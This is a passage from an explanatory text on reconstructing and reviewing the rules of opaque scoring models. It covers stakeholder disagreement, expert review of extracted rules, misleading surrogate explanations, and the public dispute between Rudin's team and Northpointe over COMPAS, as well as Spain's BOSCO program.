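No single stakeholder can check a whole specification. The lender's maintainers are the best source on how the software processes data and how it has changed, such as what it does with a blank field and when someone last modified the code. Loan officers and branch managers know about overrides. Credit-risk experts can judge whether a rule is plausible, but unless they worked on the model, they do not know whether it contains the rule.

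Applicants know what they entered and how the lender handled their case. If the software stores the 24 it fills in for a blank field, the records will show 24 months for an applicant who entered nothing, and that applicant may be the only one who can point out the discrepancy.

Even people who work with a system can disagree about what it does. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work with an energy company that wanted to replace old software for checking and calculating emissions data. The researchers identified and interviewed 14 stakeholders, including users, managers, a developer and the manager of the old system. They also held a three-round workshop to build consensus, and wrote 105 requirements for the new system. A questionnaire then asked stakeholders whether they understood each requirement,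 whether it met a need, and whether the current systems already satisfied it fully, partly or not at all.

Karper and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 on whether the requirements were understandable and 0.90 on whether they met a need, but only 0.45 on what the current systems did. There was no requirement for which all the stakeholders gave the same answer about the current systems, and a majority gave the same answer for only half of the requirements. An investigator who had interviewed one or two stakeholders would have got a confident account that several of the others would have disputed.

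Nobody compared the answers with the software, so the study measured disagreement rather than error. Some of the disagreement may have reflected real differences, since the company used different applications in different countries but the question asked about "the current systems" together. The interviews probably contributed too, because they dealt more with what people wanted than with what already worked. The participants later agreed that starting with needs instead of the existing system had probably been a mistake. Karper and colleagues recommend checking what stakeholders say against logs, reports and the software itself, and scoring each item separately for agreement and for evidence. A recovered specification can likewise keep the confidence label, which depends on tests, separate from the record of who agreed.

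### What experts find in extracted rules

An expert may be right to object to a rule even when it describes the model accurately. The best-known example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules.

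Reviewers need to say separately whether they think the model does what each claim describes and whether it should. Otherwise, if a recovered specification had included the claim "asthma lowers the predicted risk", a doctor might have rejected it as absurd, and an investigator who deferred to the doctor would have deleted a true statement about a dangerous model.

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, developed a systematic way to find such cases. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 24,508 patients. They used RuleFit, which grows many small decision trees, turns the branches into if-then rules and keeps the most useful ones. This produced 126 rules, each using three to five inputs. For each rule, fifteen clinicians saw typical values for the patients it covered, next to those for all patients, and rated the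 covered group's risk of death on a five-point scale. They did not see how many patients had died. The task took them 41 minutes on average.

The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, then investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most.

| Patients covered by the rule | How clinicians rated the risk | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
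| Very low score on a coma scale | Too high | The data gave the lowest score to patients on breathing tubes whose responses staff could not assess |
| High ratio of blood oxygen to oxygen supplied | Too low | The rule picked out patients on breathing tubes, because of how the researchers had filled in missing values |
| Over 80, with otherwise good measurements | Too high | The clinicians seem to have overestimated the effect of age |
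| High urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood | Too low | The clinicians seem to have underestimated the effect |

The oxygen rules show how filling in missing values can distort a model. The ratio was missing for 54 per cent of patients, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had replaced each missing value with the average, 332.6. The rules had cut-offs just above that, at about 337 and 342, so the patients above them had real measurements, and most had breathing tubes. Above the lower cut-off, 13 per cent of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6 per cent of those without. The clinicians had been right about oxygen, but the model was using the ratio to detect breathing tubes. An expert rating the lender's rules might similarly notice its filled-in 24 by asking why applicants who leave a field blank do better than those who have just started work.

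The last two rows of the table are a warning against treating experts as the standard. Digitale and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the method to predict when children in intensive care could come off a ventilator. They surveyed 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists about 46 rules. Overall, the ratings matched the data fairly well, with an R² of 0.66. To choose which rules to investigate, they calculated

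(model's rank − experts' rank) / standard deviation of the experts' ratings

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to differences between the two rankings when the experts agreed with one another. For example, one rule that was 9 places apart in the two rankings scored 31.2, while another that was 18 places apart scored 22.0 because the clinicians disagreed more about it.

The largest disagreement concerned children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. The clinicians thought these children were among the most likely to come off successfully in the next 12 hours, but none in the training data had done so. The rule was unreliable, because the success rate for similar children was 20 per cent in later data from the same unit and 40 per cent at a second hospital. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the clinicians also misread the question, imagining a child who was ready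 to come off after 12 hours rather than any child on a ventilator at that point. A reviewer's answer can therefore be wrong because of how the investigator described the case. Trying the description on one or two people first may prevent this.

All these researchers were trying to improve a model, so they could drop or penalise rules that experts disliked. Gennatas and colleagues found that removing the most disputed rules improved predictions on later and recoded data, but keeping only the rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used expert review and retraining to cut 389 rules to 180. On data from another hospital, the resulting system had a better balance of missed events and false alarms than the random forest it came from, but it typically gave 20 minutes' warning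 instead of 30 or 40.

An investigator recovering an existing model must not edit the rules in this way, because a rule that every expert rejects still affects people's scores. It has to stay in the specification, with the objection beside it. An investigator could, however, copy how Wang and colleagues made their rules easier to read. The 180 rules had about nine conditions each, so the team grouped them under nine short descriptions, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, and kept the full rules available underneath.

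### Why approval is weak evidence

Reviewers find it hard to notice what a description leaves out. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which law students had said such a model should never use. The researchers wrote three surrogates for the model, showed each of 41 law students either its actual rules or one of the surrogates, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

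| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Here "criminal history" means whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had missed a court date. The students particularly wanted the model to use these facts, but it used neither. The most misleading surrogate therefore added inputs that students approved of, left out those they objected to, and still matched the model's predictions 98.2 per cent of the time.

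Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The instructions also warned students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a separate trial, six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Lakkaraju and Bastani meant to mislead people, but an honest investigator whose records lacked a column for race could produce a very similar surrogate by accident.

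Showing people a model's real formula does not ensure that they will correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

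The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout, and their later experiments support this. Participants who could see the weights did better at correcting the mistake in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats removed nearly all the difference between the groups. People also predicted what the model would do most accurately when they saw a formula with two inputs, and least accurately when they saw one with eight.

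People's stated confidence in a model is a poor guide to how closely they follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded both in their first experiment. Participants reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but they followed the two models equally closely.

Professional training does not seem to prevent over-trust either. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports on data scientists' use of two tools for explaining models, one of them SHAP, based on interviews and observation with 11 people and a survey of 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies of practitioners and the public with similar results.

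None of these experiments had owners review an account of their own model. Owners know more than law students or online workers and might notice a missing input at once, but they may also have reasons to approve an account that makes their model look good. The energy company's staff did use and maintain the systems, but nobody checked their answers, so that study cannot show how often owners are wrong. The size of these effects among owners is therefore uncertain, and it is safest to measure it in each review.

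### A review procedure

Before reviewers see the specification, the investigator should ask each of them separately to list the inputs they think the model uses and any exceptions they know of. Each reviewer then looks at pairs of applicants and says which would score higher, or whether the scores would be the same. For example, the applicants in one pair might differ only in having 60 or 90 months in the job, and those in another only in having 6 months or a blank. Comparing applicants is easier than estimating exact scores, and asking first keeps the specification from influencing the answers. The lists help catch inputs missing from the specification, which reviewers are unlikely to notice when they read it later.

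Next, the investigator shows the claims one at a time and mixes in some that testing has shown to be false. This is like planting faults in a model, except that it tests the reviewer. The false claims should be plausible, such as a 15-point penalty for a missed payment when the model's actual penalty is 25. Reviewers should know in advance that some claims are false, but not which ones or how many, and they should be free to answer "don't know".

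Suppose reviewers are shown 15 claims that have passed their tests and 5 false ones. A loan officer approves 14 of the 15 and 4 of the 5, or 93 and 80 per cent. The officer is only about 1.2 times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one, so the officer's approval of an untested claim is almost no evidence that it is true. A maintainer approves 12 of the 15 and 1 of the 5, or 80 and 20 per cent. The maintainer's approval is more useful evidence, despite fewer approvals in total, because the maintainer is four times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. These figures are rough because, with only five false claims, one different answer would change the second percentage by 20 points. Afterwards, the investigator tells the reviewers which claims were false and keeps them out of the final document.

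When reviewers disagree with a claim or with each other, they should choose a case that would settle the question, write down what each expects, and run the model on it. Reviewers should also be able to try their own cases, as the six law students did. The results give critics of a model something specific to point to, which should help with the effective challenge that bank regulators expect.

Finally, the investigator records each person's answer, including dissent and "don't know". A reviewer who doesn't answer has not confirmed anything. When the energy company's stakeholders ranked their requirements, Karper and colleagues told them that anyone who missed the deadline would count as represented by their coworkers, and the Swedish users never completed the ranking. The researchers also counted the one German user's answers four times, to balance four Dutch users. Such rules may be acceptable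 for deciding what a new system should do first, but voting can't establish what an existing system does.

### Reading a disagreement

Suppose a blank job field counts as 24 months in the specification, but a maintainer says it counts as zero. For the applicant in the earlier test cases, the score would be 627 according to the specification and 615 according to the maintainer. The obvious first step is to run the case, but the result may not explain the disagreement.

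| Model's output | What the documents show | Explanation | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 615 | Not needed | The reconstruction is wrong | The investigator corrects it and retests related claims |
| 627 | A release note changed the value from 0 to 24 in 2019 | The maintainer remembers an older version | It stays, with the date of the change |
| 627 | The current design document says a blank counts as zero | The model departs from its intent | It stays, and the owner decides whether to repair the model |

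The last two rows have the same output, so no further queries could tell them apart. Old score records might show whether the value changed. It did if blank applications from before 2019 have scores that fit zero months and later ones have scores that fit 24, but the records would not show whether the change was intentional. If there are no documents or old scores, the specification should record that the model uses 24, that one maintainer remembers zero, and that the intended value is unknown.

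Before concluding that someone has misremembered, the investigator should check that everyone is discussing the same thing. The test copy of a model may be a different version from the live one, or people may be describing the lender's decision rather than the model's score. For example, a branch manager who says that missed payments make no difference to long-standing customers is wrong about the score but may be right about who gets a loan. The decision records might show whether the manager is right about loans, but running the model cannot.

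Some disputes are about whether a rule is sensible, as with the asthma rule. Running the model would show that it does lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma, which would confirm the description of the rule but not answer the doctor's objection. The owner may then want to correct the model, but needs to do so carefully. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes medical experts who suggested changes to rules that a program had learned. The researchers could test only one of the changes, an extra condition on an alert. It made the alerts more reliable, but the rule then missed more of the events it was supposed to catch.

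If the investigator cannot run the model, a disputed claim keeps the label "inferred", however many people support it. The entry should list the roles of those who disagreed, give their reasons, and describe a test case that would settle the dispute if someone later gets access to the model.

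## Outside reconstructions and the owners' replies

The review procedure assumes the owner is willing to take part. But outsiders often reconstruct a model without an invitation, and the owner, who may have a product or a past decision to defend, replies in public. Because the owner knows things the outsiders do not, the reply can correct their mistakes but can also be hard to check.

### The published equation for COMPAS

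COMPAS has separate scores for the risk of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. For each, the software calculates a raw score, which can be any number, and converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Northpointe, in its guide for practitioners, gives an equation for the raw violence score:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

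The guide does not give the weights. The last three terms are scales, each built from several questionnaire items.

Age has a large effect. The guide describes an imaginary man of 51 with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, who scores in the third of ten bands. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score in the eighth. An investigator who misjudges the effect of age is therefore likely to misjudge the other effects too.

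Rudin and colleagues tested the equation on 11,757 pretrial assessments made in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They looked at the lowest raw score at each age because an ordinary surrogate could use age to make up for the missing answers on work, education and drug use.

### Why the lowest scores are informative

The same idea works on the invented lender. Suppose an investigator has scores and debt ratios but no data on missed payments or months in the job. At any debt ratio, the highest possible score is 730 − 200 × (D / I), which goes to someone with no missed payments and at least 60 months in the job. That score is 690 at a ratio of 0.2 and 670 at 0.3, so the investigator can measure the effect of debt without the missing data.

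This fails if the file contains no such applicants at some ratios. At a ratio of 0.5 the highest possible score is 630. If everyone with that much debt had missed a payment, the highest score in the file would be at most 605, and the investigator would mistake at least 25 points lost to missed payments for an effect of debt.

For COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues assumed that the raw score is a sum of separate contributions and that only current age and age at first arrest can lower it. They also assumed that, at most ages, the records include someone with the lowest possible value on every scale whose first arrest was at their current age. If the published equation were right, the lowest scores plotted against age would then lie on a straight line with slope −(w₁ + w₂), because the two ages are equal for these people.

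The lowest scores lay on a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight segments, using 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score. For each score, they had first removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong.

| Score | Age | Fall in the lowest raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | 0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | 0.033 |
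| General | Over 50 | 0.021 |
| Violence | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| Violence | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| Violence | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Violence | Over 48 | 0.026 |

An extra year lowers the violence score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50.

Rudin and colleagues could check their assumption about the data only for the criminal history items they had. But at many ages several people shared exactly the same lowest score, which would be a strange coincidence if each had a different mix of unrecorded problems. They also sampled at most 150 people of each age to check whether the bend came from having more young people in the file, and the curve barely changed.

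The result is least certain at the youngest ages. The violence score depends partly on work and education. If nearly every 18-year-old in the file had a work or education problem, the lowest score at 18 would be too high and the curve too steep. Several people could then share the lowest score because they had the same problem.

The curve may also combine the effects of the two ages, although Rudin and colleagues treat it as the effect of current age alone. Suppose w₁ is 0.03 and w₂ is 0.02, so the lowest scores fall by 0.05 a year. Subtracting that line from the score of a 40-year-old first arrested at 18 would leave 22 × 0.02, or 0.44 points, that come from age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest but found none.

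### What was left after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted a smooth version of the age curve from everyone's score. They trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without current age. The table shows the typical error in raw points.

| Kind of model | General, without age | General, with age | Violence, without age | Violence, with age |
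|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.565 | 0.562 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.523 | 0.518 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding age reduced the error by about 1 per cent or less for the general score and by 2 to 3 per cent for the violence score. Rudin and colleagues concluded that the remainder did not seem to depend on age. If so, COMPAS probably does not use combinations such as the number of crimes per year.

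Northpointe objected that even the models "without age" had age at first arrest as an input. This is a good objection because the two ages are the same for people first arrested at their current age. The models' inputs therefore contained partial information about current age, so adding current age itself would make little difference even if the remainder depended on it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest. Training models with neither age would have answered the objection more directly.

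The criminal history items predicted the remainder poorly. For the general score, even the boosted trees had a typical error of about half a point, which is as much as the lowest score among young adults changes over nine years of age. Rudin and colleagues concluded that both scores depended only weakly on criminal history.

They also found that adding race reduced the errors by only 2 to 3 per cent, and suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica had reported a large effect of race, using a regression that sorted people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45). Within each group, the lowest scores fall with age, and Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore have been an effect of age. This weakens ProPublica's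 evidence but does not prove that race or its proxies play no part, because most of the variation in the remainder may come from answers that outsiders did not have.

### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza said that the published equation was a "clearly informal description" and that the guide containing it was "not intended to be a technical document". They added that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond the guide's scope.

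If the software transforms age before applying a weight, the equation should contain f(age) instead of age, and a curve is unsurprising. Northpointe has a point about the guide. The company, which now does business as equivant, describes the 2019 edition as an overview, and the 2012 edition is careless in places. For instance, it gives the imaginary 51-year-old a medium score for vocational and educational problems, then says he has none. But the guide also explains in words that each item is multiplied by a weight and the results are added, and it doesn't mention a transformation. It was therefore reasonable to read the equation literally, even if that reading turns out to be wrong.

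According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. This supports Rudin and colleagues' assumption that the variables' contributions are added together, as they are in any logistic model. But Northpointe did not give the transformation, so the reply did not show whether the fitted curve was right.

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables, logic and scoring processes. An agency could therefore compare the curve with the real calculation, but a defendant could not. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports that include COMPAS scores to carry a warning that Northpointe had kept the weighting of factors secret. Rudin and colleagues noted in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

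### Arrests and charges

Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. Rudin's team knew that the scales appeared to use arrests. They used charges because the arrest records did not name the offence, which they needed for the history of violence scale, and because they expected similar results.

Counting charges instead of arrests can change who seems to have the longer record. One person in the data had 7 arrests and 28 charges, and another had 9 arrests and 15 charges.

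For the new analysis, Rudin and colleagues treated all charges with the same date as one arrest. They again plotted what was left of the general score against the sum of the criminal involvement items. The lowest points now formed a somewhat clearer boundary, so the score may depend on criminal history. Their earlier finding of weak dependence probably resulted at least partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

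The boundary was still too rough to give a formula, especially for people with long criminal records, whose data are more likely to contain errors. Rudin and colleagues thought cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. They did not expect to get further without the answers about work, education and drug use.

### How many inputs COMPAS uses

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described COMPAS scores as derived from 137 questions, and Rudin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS was based on up to 137 variables. COMPAS's owner, equivant, had already disputed that number in 2018, after an article in *Science Advances* used it. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that the risk assessment had "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items measured people's needs.

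Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Rudin and colleagues accepted in their reply that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The software combines these 26 items (9 on violence, 5 on noncompliance and 12 on work and education) into three scales. The three scales and the two ages make up the five terms of the published equation. The company's statement does not list its six inputs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number six comes from a different score, a later version or another way of counting.

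Counting the questionnaire items is more useful for finding errors, because a wrong answer to any item that feeds a scale may change the score, while counting the scales is more useful for checking the final equation. The company's reply corrected the impression that all 137 answers affect the risk scores, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) refers more carefully to "a subset of 137 input variables". A recovered specification should list the items and the scales and show how the items feed the scales, rather than give a single number of inputs.

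### Two different age curves

Tan and colleagues' additive surrogate for COMPAS assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19. Rudin and colleagues fitted curves in which the youngest people have the highest risk. The two sets of curves estimate different things, so the results don't conflict as they would if both described the COMPAS formula.

The surrogate's curve shows how the average score varies with age among people whose recorded inputs are otherwise alike, so it includes the effect of any missing answers that vary with age. The other curve shows the lowest score at each age, where the missing answers should add nothing if the assumptions hold.

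For the general score, the lowest score is about 0.34 points (6 × 0.056) higher at age 19 than at 25. Suppose that unrecorded problems with drugs and work add, on average, 0.5 points more at 25 than at 19. The average score would then be 0.16 points lower at 19, even though the formula assigns higher risk to younger people. The curves of lowest and average scores would both be correct, but anyone who took the average curve to show how the formula uses age would get the direction wrong.

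This explanation is plausible but untested. Few people in the data were under 21, so the surrogate's curve may be unreliable for that age group. The conversion from raw scores to the 1-to-10 scale is an unlikely cause, because it keeps people in the same order.

The lowest scores are better evidence about the formula than the surrogate is, particularly since Northpointe's guide also describes age as lowering the score. The surrogate better reflects the scores that young defendants received. An agency with the software could settle the question by entering the same answers twice, changing only the current age from 19 to 25 and keeping the age at first arrest at 18.

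### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity discount

BOSCO is a program that the Spanish government provides to electricity companies to decide which households qualify for a discount on their bills. It applies fixed rules and does not predict anything. The rules are supposed to implement published regulations, so an investigator who finds that the program departs from the regulations has found a fault, without needing to ask what the designers intended.

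Civio, a Spanish transparency non-profit, heard from people whom BOSCO had refused although they appeared to qualify. It asked the government for the program's source code and documentation, and obtained a functional description and test cases but not the code. It compared these with the regulations and concluded that the program was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount.

Each kind of evidence had a different weakness. Rejected applicants can reveal wrongful refusals, but people who receive a discount by mistake have little reason to complain. A functional description records what the program should do, which may differ from what the running version does. Test cases cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

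These sources provide much stronger evidence together. Suppose the regulations exclude a benefit from household income, but the functional description counts it. If a test case with that benefit ends in a refusal, and real applicants who receive the benefit also report refusals, the fault is almost certainly in the program's rule. If the description and test cases are right but applicants still report refusals, the cause may be the program's code or the personal data it receives.

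The government refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and later security. Two lower courts accepted the refusal. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and ordered the government to give Civio access to the source code.

The government's arguments were about who may see the program, so they could not refute Civio's claims about the errors. The judgment did not settle whether Civio was right either, because it dealt with the right to read the code and not with what the code does. Reading the code can show whether a rule matches the regulations, but explaining an individual refusal also requires the data BOSCO used for that household and the version of the program running at the time.

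### How much weight an owner's reply deserves

The most useful correction in Northpointe's reply was that COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin and colleagues tested this on records they already had, and their result became clearer, as expected if the company was right. An owner's interest in the dispute matters little when outsiders can check the correction.

The statement that the guide was informal is harder to use, because it gives a reason to doubt the published equation without supplying the right one. The owner could have given the same reply to almost any curve that Rudin and colleagues found, so it is not evidence for their particular curve. An owner who wants to settle such a point can publish the transformation or, if it is secret, give predicted scores for test cases that the critics choose.

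General explanations also cannot settle individual cases. Rudin and colleagues listed people with long criminal records and very low violence scores, including one with 22 arrests and the lowest score, 1. They argued that gaps in their own data could explain scores that seem too high but not scores that seem too low, so some inputs were probably wrong or missing when the software ran. Northpointe warns in its guide that such patterns can arise without any error, usually among older people with a late first arrest. Either explanation could be right for a given person, and finding out which would require the inputs the software used and a recalculation of the score.

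According to Rudin and colleagues, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose COMPAS form contained an error, could not get his parole decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. The company or an agency with full access could have recalculated the score with the corrected answer.

An owner's interest can also affect how it interprets undisputed results. The *Science Advances* article reported that a very simple method predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Critics have used such findings to argue that COMPAS is unnecessary. In its 2018 statement, equivant questioned how the simple method had been tested, but took the similar accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS worked. Similar accuracy is compatible with both views and does not show whether the company's description of the formula is complete.

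Owners sometimes evaluate their own models. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* credits the previous validation at that New Mexico jail, in 2020, to Jackson and Mendoza, apparently the same people who replied for Northpointe. They may have done the work well, and they presumably knew the model better than most outsiders, but an agency relying on such a study would still need someone independent to repeat at least part of it. An owner could also treat an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones.

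Critics have interests too. Rudin and colleagues were arguing against secret models, and Civio campaigns for access to public information. But Rudin and colleagues published their code and used records that others could obtain, so Northpointe could find specific faults in their analysis. Outsiders could not examine Northpointe's calculation in the same way.
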